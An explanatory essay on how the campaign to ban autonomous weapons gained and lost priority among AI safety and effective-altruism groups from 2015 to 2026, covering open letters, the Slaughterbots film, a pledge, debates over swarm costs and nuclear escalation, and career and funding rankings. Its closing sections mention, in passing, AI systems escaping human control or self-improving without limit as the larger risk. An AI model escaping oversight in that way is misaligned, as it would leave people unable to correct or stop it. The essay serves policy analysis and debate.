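# How the campaign against autonomous weapons gained and lost standing in AI safety circles since 2015

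## How AI researchers took up the campaign, 2015 to 2019

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots" and have pressed governments since 2013 to ban them by treaty. In July 2015, well over a thousand AI researchers joined the effort by signing an open letter against a military AI arms race. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, helped organise the letter and hosted it.

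FLI also belongs to AI safety circles, a smaller group of researchers, funders, advisers and campaigners who work on catastrophic or existential risk from AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many people in these circles have ties to effective altruism, a movement that ranks causes by how much good an extra person or dollar can do. Within a few years of the letter, many of them doubted that autonomous weapons were worth their effort, and after 2022 they turned their attention to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. The war in Ukraine, votes at the United Nations and a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War then made autonomous weapons an urgent issue again.

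### Weapons, control and the UN forum

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gave the example of armed quadcopters, small drones that can search for and kill people who meet criteria set in advance. It excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions. In practice, the difference can be a single setting. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described sentry robots in Korea's Demilitarized Zone in an NPR interview carried by GBH (2015). He said they can track a person two miles away and shoot accurately. In one mode the robot waits for a human to approve the shot, but "if you flip the switch", Russell said, it fires by itself.

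Much of the debate concerns "meaningful human control", a phrase for how far a person must understand and decide each use of force. Richard Moyes, who heads the British disarmament group Article 36, coined it in 2013. He applied it to individual attacks and required at least adequate information about the context, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability for the people who planned and carried out the attack. Heather Roff, who later developed the idea with Moyes, recalls in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that he privately called it a "political concept", meant to get states to a negotiating table. Campaigners and some governments took it up, but its meaning stayed open. *Meaningful Human Control* (Roff and Moyes, 2021) still listed as matters for negotiation what the human must control (the device, or the wider situation in which soldiers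 use it) and how much of that control engineers could program into the machine. Roff insists that the phrase only ever meant human rules and processes that govern the use of force, though many people in the debate have taken it to mean that a person must pull every trigger.

Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 member states first met on the subject in 2014. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single government can hold up all the others. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in the Future of Life Institute's *Handful of Countries* (2018), 28 countries wanted a ban in November 2018, while Russia, Israel, Australia, South Korea and the United States would not support negotiating any new treaty. Russia alone got the 2019 talks cut from ten days to seven. The Campaign pointed out that the CCW had failed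 in the same way on landmines and cluster munitions, and that willing states had then negotiated treaties banning those weapons outside the CCW.

The Campaign is a coalition of non-governmental organisations, which Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated in those years. A photograph in Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) shows the Campaign in London's Parliament Square in April 2013, with a robot handing out leaflets. So the AI researchers joined a campaign that human rights and disarmament groups had already built.

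### The letter of July 2015

Accounts differ slightly on who started the letter. NPR credited the idea to Russell, while Conn (2017) reported in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, written for FLI, that Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales "took the lead". Both men announced the letter in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Russell had spoken to governments at the CCW that April, and as co-author of the field's standard textbook he had the standing to win colleagues' support.

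The signers acknowledged the dispute over whether robots spare soldiers' lives or make it easier to go to war, but argued that the key question was whether a global arms race would start. They thought autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, and that if any major military power pushed ahead, the others would follow. Because the weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, need no rare or costly materials, the signers predicted that every significant military could mass-produce them and that they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The weapons would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market, and would be well suited to assassination or to killing a particular ethnic group.

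A second argument concerned the profession's reputation. Most chemists and biologists do not want to build chemical or biological weapons, and they backed the treaties against them. The signers wrote that AI researchers likewise did not want others to tarnish their field by building AI weapons and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of AI's benefits. Russell made the same point to NPR. This was a good reason for an AI researcher to sign, and it had nothing to do with human extinction. The letter mentions neither extinction nor AI systems escaping human control.

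The letter ended by calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". "Offensive" exempts defensive systems, and "beyond meaningful human control" exempts any weapon that people control well enough, but the signers defined neither term. People who wanted to outlaw nearly all autonomy in weapons could therefore sign alongside people who objected only to swarms of assassin drones. The letter also contains no proposal for how states would check on one another, which is a real gap because its argument starts from the premise that a single defector would set off an arms race.

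The open letter gathered signatures quickly. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people on 29 July, a day after the announcement. By 15 January 2016 there were 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others, according to an update to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). The number of researchers then barely grew, reaching a little over 3,100 nineteen months later. The total on FLI's page had reached 34,378 by May 2026.

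The press noticed Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Steve Wozniak, but other signatories mattered more to AI safety circles. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, signed along with 21 of the lab's staff. So did Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had helped to found FLI, and the philosopher Huw Price. Tallinn and Price had also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) announced their signatures on the day of the launch. People whose main worry was existential risk were among the letter's most prominent supporters from the start.

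### Asilomar, the founders and a film

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathered researchers and executives at Asilomar in California to agree on principles for AI. Existential-risk centres from Cambridge and Oxford took part. FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that the institute surveyed participants on each version of each principle and kept 23, each supported by at least 90% of them. Principle 18 read in full, "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It came just before the heading "Longer-Term Issues", under which the drafters put their caution about the upper limits of AI's capabilities.

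Agreement was broad partly because the principle committed nobody to anything. Dan Weld of the University of Washington hoped there would be no such race, but he told Conn that the principle bothered him because it had no "operational form". Each side in a race can say that it is only making its weapons more accurate while the other side races. Bart Selman of Cornell distinguished whether a race should be avoided from whether it can be. The vote also combined supporters who had different reasons. Walsh feared "stupid AI", meaning weapons that armies were already preparing to use even though they could not tell soldiers from civilians. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville thought an AI arms race would likely end in existential catastrophe.

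In August 2017 Walsh organised a second letter, this time from company founders. It had 116 signers (World Economic Forum, *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons*, 2017) from nearly 100 companies in 26 countries (Conn, *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*, 2017). They addressed it to the CCW, whose members had agreed in December 2016 to set up a formal group of governmental experts. The group was due to hold its first meeting on the day the letter was released, but the UN had cancelled the meeting because a few states had not paid their dues.

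Both headlines referred to a ban, but the word does not appear in *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. In it, the founders asked governments to work at preventing an arms race and to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". FLI's announcement also named Hassabis as a signer, although Mustafa Suleyman is the only person from DeepMind on the list attached to the letter. These discrepancies are small, but they show how publicity can make a cautious letter seem stronger than it is.

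Russell had meanwhile concluded that his argument was not getting through. A very senior US defence official had told him, in all seriousness, that experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the rogue AI of the *Terminator* films, which was not the risk Russell had meant. So he wrote a one-page outline for a short film. A production company rewrote most of it, and FLI paid for the film. *Slaughterbots*, just under eight minutes long, came out on 12 November 2017. In its opening scene, a chief executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone with face recognition and a small explosive charge. The drone flies at a mannequin and blasts open its skull. The film then turns to assassinations and terrorist attacks. Russell and FLI screened it in Geneva during the expert group's first meeting, at an event of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, as Common Dreams (2017)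 reported.

Russell explained the reasoning behind the film in an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. An attacker with a few dozen drones has no reason to automate them, because human pilots can fly them remotely. An attacker who wants to launch tens of thousands cannot find enough pilots and must hand the decision to software, and the number of deaths then depends only on how much hardware the attacker buys. On this argument, autonomy turns a small weapon into a weapon of mass destruction. Russell also used the argument to answer the complaint that a treaty would disarm only the law-abiding. He said that anyone can look up the recipe for a chemical weapon, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has kept large quantities off the market, partly because chemical companies must check who their customers are. A treaty on autonomous weapons could work the same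 way, with drone makers reporting large orders.

This argument is stronger than the one in the 2015 letter and, because it is about scale, closer to what people who study catastrophic risk look for. It is still not about AI takeover, and Russell had made the film specifically to separate the two issues. He put the chance of a ban within ten years at less than 50% and thought something weaker was more likely: an informal moratorium, confidence-building measures such as notifying rivals of new weapons, or a partial ban covering only weapons aimed at people.

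### The pledge of 2018

With the CCW moving slowly, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked researchers and companies to make their own commitment. Its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) committed signers not to take part in, or support, the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, announced it in Stockholm on 18 July 2018, when over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed. Google DeepMind signed as a company, and Hassabis, Musk, Russell and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed as individuals. Kumar (2018), in *FLI July, 2018 Newsletter*, put the total at over 220 organisations and 2,800 people by 4 August.

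Signing the pledge was a greater commitment than signing the earlier letters, because it concerned the signer's own conduct, but how much greater depended on the signer. A robotics company with defence customers might lose business, while a university researcher who had never thought of building weapons gave up nothing. The press release in *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018) limited the term "lethal autonomous weapons" to those that identify, target and kill a person with no human making the final decision. It exempted the drones of the day and systems that only defend against other weapons. The pledge also included no means of checking whether signers kept it. Dozens of researchers had made a greater commitment earlier that year when they cut ties with KAIST, a South Korean university, over its reported work with a defence firm. *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never,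 Ever Help Anyone* (Meyer, 2018) reported that KAIST then promised to do no research on autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control.

### How to judge the cause's standing

By the end of 2018, the campaign had two letters, a principle, a film and a pledge, with support from many of the most famous people in AI. This support does not show that AI safety circles had made the campaign a priority, because signing takes a few minutes and does not oblige anyone to put one cause above another. FLI's 2023 letter for a pause in training the most powerful AI models had 31,810 signatures in May 2026, fewer than the weapons letter (which had been open for nearly eight years longer), but nobody would infer that weapons were the bigger concern. The Asilomar survey has the same defect. All 23 principles cleared 90% support, so the survey shows only that few people objected to them.

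Choices about how to use limited resources are better evidence. Funders have to turn applicants down, career advisers who tell people where they can do the most good have to rank problems, and a campaigning group has to decide what its staff will do next. Written arguments also help, because they show whether someone has compared the cause with the alternatives or only approved of it.

Weapons received a small share of the first large round of AI safety grants, even though enthusiasm for the campaign was at its height. In the summer of 2015, a few weeks before the weapons letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists projects on learning human preferences, keeping superintelligent systems aligned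 with human values and making AI explain its decisions. It highlights one on weapons, Roff's study of meaningful human control. That grant was for $136,918, or about 2% of the money, according to FLI's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's new centre for AI strategy at Oxford was due to receive $1.5 million. These figures are only a rough guide to funders' priorities, because the programme was for research and a treaty campaign mostly needs lobbyists and publicity.

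FLI, by contrast, worked on the campaign regularly. Its research priorities of January 2015 already included autonomous weapons, and its newsletter that August put the Future of Life Institute (2015) letter on weapons next to the safety grants. In August 2018 FLI attended the CCW talks in Geneva. Such regular work made FLI unusual in AI safety circles, so its involvement is weak evidence of how the rest of them treated the campaign.

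Among researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, there was very little writing on the subject. The tag page for it on their main forum, the Alignment Forum's *Autonomous Weapons*, shows two posts, a newsletter issue and a podcast episode, neither from before 2020. Tags miss things, so the true number is probably somewhat higher. Some of those who did speak up were unpersuaded: *Slaughterbots* had critics who called it a distraction from the real danger, AI that improves itself without limit, an objection taken up in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*

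## Whether people worried about existential risk should work on it

In November 2020 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI, published *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, which made the case to people who had not taken up the campaign. He had not seen the opposing argument "in any detail or in writing", but FLI had a strong impression that parts of effective altruism were sceptical. This was two years before ChatGPT, so the doubts did not begin with the rush to frontier models.

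A written case against the campaign did exist. Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, posted *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017) on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, about a week after the company founders' letter to the UN. A much longer review followed in 2019. Aguirre read both only after he had written his essay, and Bogosian then argued with him in the comments. Christian Ruhl of Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, took a position between theirs in *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (May 2022). He agreed that the dangers were serious and neglected but thought a ban was the wrong way to reduce them.

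### A rehearsal for governing AGI

Aguirre argued that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would look much like a race to build autonomous weapons. In both, competitors who fear losing give up safety before anything else, governments get involved, and secrecy is likely. Early versions are dangerous because they work poorly, and later ones because of how capable they are. Military rivals would need institutions and experience to stop such a race, and these take years to build. The OECD and similar bodies that work on AI rules leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they get no practice at the hardest disputes. Aguirre thought autonomous weapons were the easiest place to start, because the public disliked them and few companies yet profited from them.

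In comments on the essay, Bogosian doubted that the win would be easy, because defence companies could come to support the weapons and governments would hold on to them more tightly as they proved useful in battle. Bogosian also asked what anyone had learned from the Ottawa Treaty, which bans landmines, that would help with AGI. Aguirre thought that the Biological Weapons Convention was the better comparison, and that an agreement on something militaries did not care about would be poor practice. This reply weakens his claim that the win would be easy, because the weapons have to matter enough for a treaty to be instructive but little enough that the major powers will give them up. Aguirre's candidate for such a weapon was the small anti-personnel drone of *Slaughterbots*, which he thought offered major powers little advantage.

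Readers raised other doubts on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write and where Aguirre also posted the essay. One commenter saw at least a 30% chance that the first powerful AGI would come from efforts to do science or sell services, in which case a treaty about warfare would be poor preparation. Aguirre agreed that weapons work would matter less in that case, but he wanted to prepare for several scenarios.

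The same commenter did not see where a treaty could draw the line, and wanted a workable proposal before any campaign. Requiring a human in the loop, the commenter argued, changes little if that person sits in an office and clicks "confirm" without understanding the machine's choice. Another pointed out that delivery firms, farms and universities were all developing the navigation software that an armed drone needs, so there would be little difference between a legal product and a banned weapon. Aguirre accepted that determined people would get hold of some such weapons, but thought amateurs' drones would be far less dangerous than what major militaries would produce in an open arms race. He would first prohibit a few well-defined classes, exempt systems that mainly shoot down missiles or other unmanned objects, and leave the cases in between to negotiators. His proposal is more precise than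 the 2015 letter, though it leaves the hardest cases open.

Another objection on LessWrong was that if AI safety people lobbied for a useless or harmful rule on weapons, officials and companies might not trust them enough to listen when they later asked for rules on advanced AI. Aguirre's intuition was that each agreement makes the next one easier, though he admitted he could be wrong. Neither side offered evidence beyond a few historical examples.

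### What a swarm would cost

Aguirre defined a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many people with very little support. Small anti-personnel drones would qualify. He estimated that mass production with near-future technology might bring their price to $100 each. If half of them succeed, each death takes two drones, or $200. Doubling that to cover delivery gives $400 a death, so 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. A nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and Aguirre cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton strike on downtown San Francisco would kill 200,000 people, so the cost per death is similar. The drones would be far cheaper to develop. He thought the 200,000 drones could fit into a 40-foot shipping container, which is tight but possible, at about a third of a litre each. He also expected people to use such a weapon more readily than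 a nuclear one, because it leaves buildings standing and can pick out its victims.

Bogosian replied that a $100 micro-drone flies only about 100 metres, and that consumer drones with a range of one to eight kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars without explosives or a targeting computer. At 20 kilometres an hour, a swarm from a single container would need half an hour to reach targets ten kilometres away. By then, people who heard the first explosions would have warned others by phone. Most people are indoors or in vehicles at any given time, and attackers would need larger drones to break in. Cities could also install anti-drone guns or launch defensive drones. Bogosian thought that only a state could order hundreds of thousands of killer drones.

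Aguirre called this analysis speculative and said it assumed attackers would make little progress. He added that protecting every soft target would be a heavy burden to accept in order to allow the weapons. But he agreed that the greater danger came from smaller states that build or buy a swarm, part of which might later reach a rogue group.

Aguirre's calculation can be adjusted for these objections. If a drone with enough range costs $1,000, and shelter and defences cut the success rate to one in twenty, each death costs $40,000 and 100,000 deaths cost $4 billion. A terrorist group could not pay that, and a government that already had warheads would find it a bad bargain, but a large military could afford it. Bogosian's points therefore weaken the comparison with nuclear weapons more than they weaken the claim that a state could build such a swarm.

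In *What happens when war gets automated?* (Founders Pledge, 2026), Matt Lerner, the organization's head of research, returned to the $400 estimate and reported that Ukraine's drones could kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000. The price of killing soldiers at a front may be a poor guide to the price of attacking a city whose people have taken shelter. Lerner also cited forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, who saw a 75% chance that "slaughterbots" would kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. Fifty deaths would be terrible, but far fewer than the 100,000 in Aguirre's example, which is itself far short of extinction. Aguirre told a commenter that, in the medium term, he expected autonomous weapons to cause a global catastrophe mainly by setting off a nuclear war.

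### Whether autonomy makes a great war likelier

Aguirre argues that military commanders want to predict what their own weapons will do, but an enemy's weapons can exploit whatever is predictable. He concludes that rival militaries will give their machines more speed and more freedom to improvise, until the machines react to each other in ways that nobody foresaw and too fast for anyone to stop. A commenter on LessWrong disputed that predictability makes weapons easier to exploit, arguing that attackers in computer security exploit behaviour that designers do not understand. A military that feared exploitation would, on this view, want its machines to be more predictable.

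Bogosian accepted that machines could escalate a clash faster than people, but thought the clash would be easier to settle because a government can accept compensation for lost machines but not for dead soldiers. The 2019 review compared such incidents to flash crashes on Wall Street, which often pass without a recession, and added that fast automatic defences would deter surprise attacks. Bogosian also saw a contradiction in Aguirre's case, which held that the weapons would raise the risk of dangerous escalation and that their users would think them safe. Both could be true if leaders misjudge the risk.

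A simpler worry is that governments will start more wars if they no longer lose soldiers. Bogosian replied that if half of the people killed in a war are civilians, replacing every soldier with a machine would halve the deaths, so wars would have to become more than twice as frequent before the total rose. If three quarters are civilians, the frequency of wars would have to rise by more than a third. This is a good reply for wars of ordinary size, but the deaths from a single nuclear war would outweigh the lives saved.

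Aguirre therefore compared the soldiers' lives that machines would save with the extra risk of nuclear war. Let N be the number of soldiers' lives saved and M the number of deaths in a nuclear war. Let Pn be the probability of nuclear war without autonomous weapons, and Py the probability with them. Expected deaths are N + PnM if people do the fighting and PyM if machines do. Autonomy therefore costs lives on balance if

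(Py − Pn)M > N.

A commenter corrected Aguirre's printed formula for the difference in deaths, (Py − Pn)(M − N). The error matters because, under the printed version, any rise in the probability, however small, counts against autonomous weapons, and the soldiers they save no longer count in their favour.

Bogosian estimated that automation would save about 650,000 lives in 30 years if it cut the 87,000 annual deaths in state-based conflicts by a quarter. Aguirre put the deaths in a large nuclear war at 1 to 7 billion. At the midpoint of 4 billion, automation would cancel the lives saved if it raised the probability of nuclear war over those 30 years by about 0.016 percentage points (650,000 divided by 4 billion). This break-even rise is 0.065 points with 1 billion deaths and about 0.009 points with 7 billion.

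Those changes are very small compared with the estimates Aguirre cited for the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, which ran from about 0.5% to 20%. If the chance is 10%, autonomy does net harm once it raises the chance above 10.016%. Aguirre's own example was a rise of one tenth, which would take the chance from 10% to 11% and add 40 million expected deaths, about 60 times the lives that Bogosian's automation would save. At the lowest estimates, a 0.5% chance and 1 billion deaths, a rise of one tenth causes 500,000 expected deaths, and automation comes out slightly ahead. Bogosian conceded that the nuclear risk seemed much more important than some of the direct effects, but thought a rise of one tenth too pessimistic.

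Nobody has measured the real rise, or established that there would be one. If clashes between machines are easier to settle, Py could be lower than Pn, and the billions of deaths in M would then count in favour of autonomy. The calculation is a strong argument for studying escalation, but whether to oppose the weapons depends on whether Py is higher or lower than Pn, and both sides are guessing about that.

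Bogosian thought campaigners were neglecting another danger, which was who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle. Soldiers and police sometimes refuse to save a government, as they had recently in Sudan, Armenia and Bolivia, but obedient machines would not refuse. A commenter on Aguirre's essay argued that a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow would itself be an existential catastrophe.

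### Stigma, bans and smaller steps

By 2019 Bogosian thought, with a lot of uncertainty, that autonomous weapons were more likely to do good than harm. Machines do not kill out of anger or fatigue, and a military that needs them to tell friend from enemy has to build them to choose targets carefully. In 2017 Bogosian also argued that weapons would be a good testing ground for AI safety, because people would set the strictest standards for machines built to kill. (A disclosure under the post mentions work on a research proposal for the US Army.) This reasoning holds only if armies wait until the machines are ready, and a government losing a war may not wait.

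Bogosian also argued that, even if the weapons are bad, a stigma that takes hold only in Western democracies weakens them and gives China and Russia less reason to sign an agreement. The campaign had most of its influence in those democracies, where Google, for example, left the Pentagon's Project Maven after its employees protested. Bogosian had fewer objections to careful diplomacy towards an international treaty. Aguirre answered that he too wanted an agreement that bound everyone, and that governments would not reach one until people saw the weapons as wrong. Bogosian replied that a country also needs to be willing to build a weapon if it wants to use it as a bargaining chip.

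Ruhl asked what a donor should fund, leaving the moral argument aside. In Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, the main dangers are strategic: faster decisions, operators who trust machines too much, accidents in complex systems, and military competition that makes AGI less safe. Ruhl advised donors to concentrate on these dangers, including their effects on nuclear stability. He also advised focusing on the few states most likely to use the weapons, perhaps starting with talks between two of them. He preferred confidence-building measures, one of the weaker outcomes that Russell had thought more likely than a ban. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as an example of Cold War cooperation to avoid miscalculation.

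UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, also recommends such measures and calls a blanket ban on AI technologies "unfeasible and unrealistic". That objection doesn't apply to FLI's proposal, which was never so broad. Russell (2022) wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that he did not want to ban every military use of AI and that some uses, such as better detection of surprise attacks, could be beneficial.

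Aguirre's own account of escalation strengthens Ruhl's position. Aguirre would start by banning anti-personnel weapons, but the war he feared most begins with machines fighting other machines, many of which would stay legal. A successful ban would therefore leave much of the nuclear risk in place. For those machines, he too proposed rules on tracking, proliferation and human control. But an understanding between Washington and Beijing would do little to stop a small state from buying a swarm, and Aguirre doubted that anything less than an international agreement would help much.

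Smaller steps can also be hard to get. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, who warned in February 2026 that UN negotiations risked losing touch with what militaries were doing. His warning followed a summit on military AI in Spain where China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign a joint declaration. A declaration commits a state to less than a treaty does, so the refusal makes both Ruhl's approach and a ban look less achievable.

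Founders Pledge has publicly kept to Ruhl's view. Lerner wrote in 2026 that the danger had come closer, and that years of quiet dialogue, partly funded by Founders Pledge, had helped bring about Presidents Biden and Xi's commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. Founders Pledge's grants have a somewhat different emphasis. Its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) lists about $1.7 million for ten projects, mostly on nuclear risk, advanced AI and biosecurity, and none specifically on autonomous weapons. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports over $1 million more for testing and governing frontier models. The closest recent match to Ruhl's advice is a $100,000 grant in October 2026 for talks on AI and nuclear risk, listed in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*.

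### Whether one more person would make a difference

Someone could accept most of Aguirre's case and still work on something else. Human rights and disarmament groups already run the treaty campaign, and an alignment researcher who joins it gives up work that few other people can do. Aguirre replied that only a few groups were very active. Ruhl added that the largest of them concentrate on humanitarian harm, which leaves few people and little money for the strategic risks. Philanthropists give only $1 million to $4 million a year to backchannel diplomacy programmes that involve the United States, according to Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program*, so a modest donation could make a difference there. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) makes a similar point about expertise, calling the effects of AI on combat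 and military decisions "understudied".

These replies establish that the field is small, but a person choosing a career needs to know more than that. Bogosian asked for at least a comparison with campaigns on hypersonic missiles and AI-enabled cyberweapons. Aguirre agreed that other technologies deserved attention but did not make that comparison or one with alignment research. His calculation also compares a world with autonomous weapons to one without them, so a campaign with a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing them is worth about a hundredth of the difference.

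Aguirre had also heard people say that the campaign would antagonise the US military and weaken AI safety advocates' influence on other matters. The worry is reasonable for anyone who expects to need the Pentagon's help with advanced AI. He called it "terribly misguided". He argued that limits on the weapons would serve American security, that officials were missing the danger because they heard too little from AI experts, and that the military is too large and divided to be antagonised as a whole. He gave no example of a campaigner who had gained or lost access, and the people who raised the worry do not seem to have published one.

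### The points in dispute

| Point | Reason to work on autonomous weapons | Reason to work on something else | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Rivals would learn how to restrain a military AI race before AGI arrives. | AGI may come from civilian work, and a bad rule could cost trust. | Evidence that earlier arms treaties made later ones easier |
| Scale of harm | A state could build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. | Range, shelter and defences limit the deaths, which fall far short of extinction. | Realistic tests of swarms against defended towns |
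| Escalation | A tiny rise in the risk of nuclear war outweighs the soldiers saved. | Governments may settle clashes between machines more easily. | Studies of how crises unfold when machines, not people, are lost |
| Tractability | The weapons are unpopular, and a treaty could begin with a narrow class. | Major powers resist, and stigma may bind only democracies. | Major powers' willingness to accept even modest limits |
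| An extra person's work | Few people study the strategic risks, and small grants go far. | Others run the treaty campaign, and alignment needs scarce skills. | A direct comparison with work on other risks |

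## How frontier models took the attention and brought weapons back

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a letter about a different race, the one among AI labs. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

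The pause letter raises questions about propaganda, jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and "loss of control of our civilization", but does not mention weapons, war or the military. Russell, Musk, Wozniak, Tallinn and Price had backed the 2015 weapons letter and signed this one too. Hassabis, who had signed both the weapons letter and the 2018 pledge, is not among the prominent signers FLI listed. A pause would have interrupted Google DeepMind's main work, whereas a ban on killer robots would have affected it little.

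Critics asked whether the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had stopped caring about the harms AI was already doing. FLI denied this in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter. It listed "weaponization" among present harms, next to bias and misinformation, and named arms control for autonomous weapons as one of several efforts it had supported. FLI had not abandoned the campaign, but it now cited weapons to show that it still cared about present harms.

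### Counting signatures

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* gives totals for the two weapons appeals and the pause letter. A later list from the institute adds a 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

| Appeal | What the signers supported | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons letter, 2015 | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | 34,378 |
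| Weapons pledge, 2018 | Taking no part in lethal autonomous weapons | 5,218 |
| Pause letter, 2023 | At least six months without training models more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | 134,015 |

The 2025 statement has almost four times as many signatures as the weapons letter, but the four appeals had different audiences and made different requests. The weapons letter was written for AI and robotics researchers, and the pledge committed signatories to limits on their own conduct. FLI's newsletter readership also grew, from over 40,000 to over 70,000. The pause letter leaked early and at first included false names added by pranksters. FLI says it now verifies email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names.

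How fast people signed is slightly better evidence than the totals. The pause letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, about six weeks after publication, while the weapons letter had just over 20,000 after nearly six months. The faster signing is consistent with a real rise in concern about frontier models, though publicity around ChatGPT could also explain much of it.

### Where a career adviser puts military AI

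80,000 Hours, a nonprofit close to effective altruism, advises people on how to do the most good with their careers and ranks the world's problems to guide them. In June 2026, its site menu listed seven core problems: advanced AI systems that seek power for themselves, people who use advanced AI to concentrate power, engineered pandemics, war between great powers, climate change, global health and factory farming. It also listed six "emerging priorities", including space governance and the moral status of digital minds. Autonomous weapons were on neither list. The career paths on the menu included nuclear weapons safety and China-related AI governance, but nothing on military AI.

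Autonomous weapons come up instead as one cause of a larger war. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance of a war between great powers in roughly the next 30 years at about one in three, and the chance of war directly causing an existential catastrophe in the next century at 0.05% to 2%. According to the profile, AI might control large groups of lethal autonomous weapons and might speed up fighting until people have no time to negotiate. 80,000 Hours considers making military AI safer a promising area, but says working directly on risks from AI, bioweapons or nuclear weapons may do more good. Thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks already work on preventing war.

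The lack of a separate entry doesn't prove that 80,000 Hours is indifferent to autonomous weapons. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* explains that in June 2025 it folded nuclear weapons into great power conflict too, because the worst wars would probably involve them. 80,000 Hours has also published a long interview on autonomous weapons with Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on them. Still, readers choosing a problem to work on will not find autonomous weapons listed as an option.

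ChatGPT's release also can't fully explain the ranking, because 80,000 Hours has put risks from advanced AI and pandemics at the top since 2016, less than two years after the weapons letter. It narrowed its coverage in April 2025, when it decided to concentrate on the transition to a world with AGI and stopped actively investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI.

### The reasons for the move, and a reply

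80,000 Hours gives three main reasons for concentrating on advanced AI. It could cause human extinction. The harm could come soon because progress is fast, and according to its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, progress has been faster than the organisation expected in 2016. Few people are working on the problem: fewer than 10,000 on reducing AI risks of all kinds, and probably around 1,000 on alignment and on control (ways to stop AI systems from doing damage if alignment fails).

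None of these reasons was written with autonomous weapons in mind, and two also apply to them. Military AI benefits from the same technical progress, and Ruhl had found that very few people studied its strategic risks. The case for moving away from weapons therefore rests mostly on the stakes. An AI system that escapes human control could threaten everyone, while a drone swarm would probably have to set off a nuclear war to do comparable damage. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely has much less reason to prioritize frontier models over weapons.

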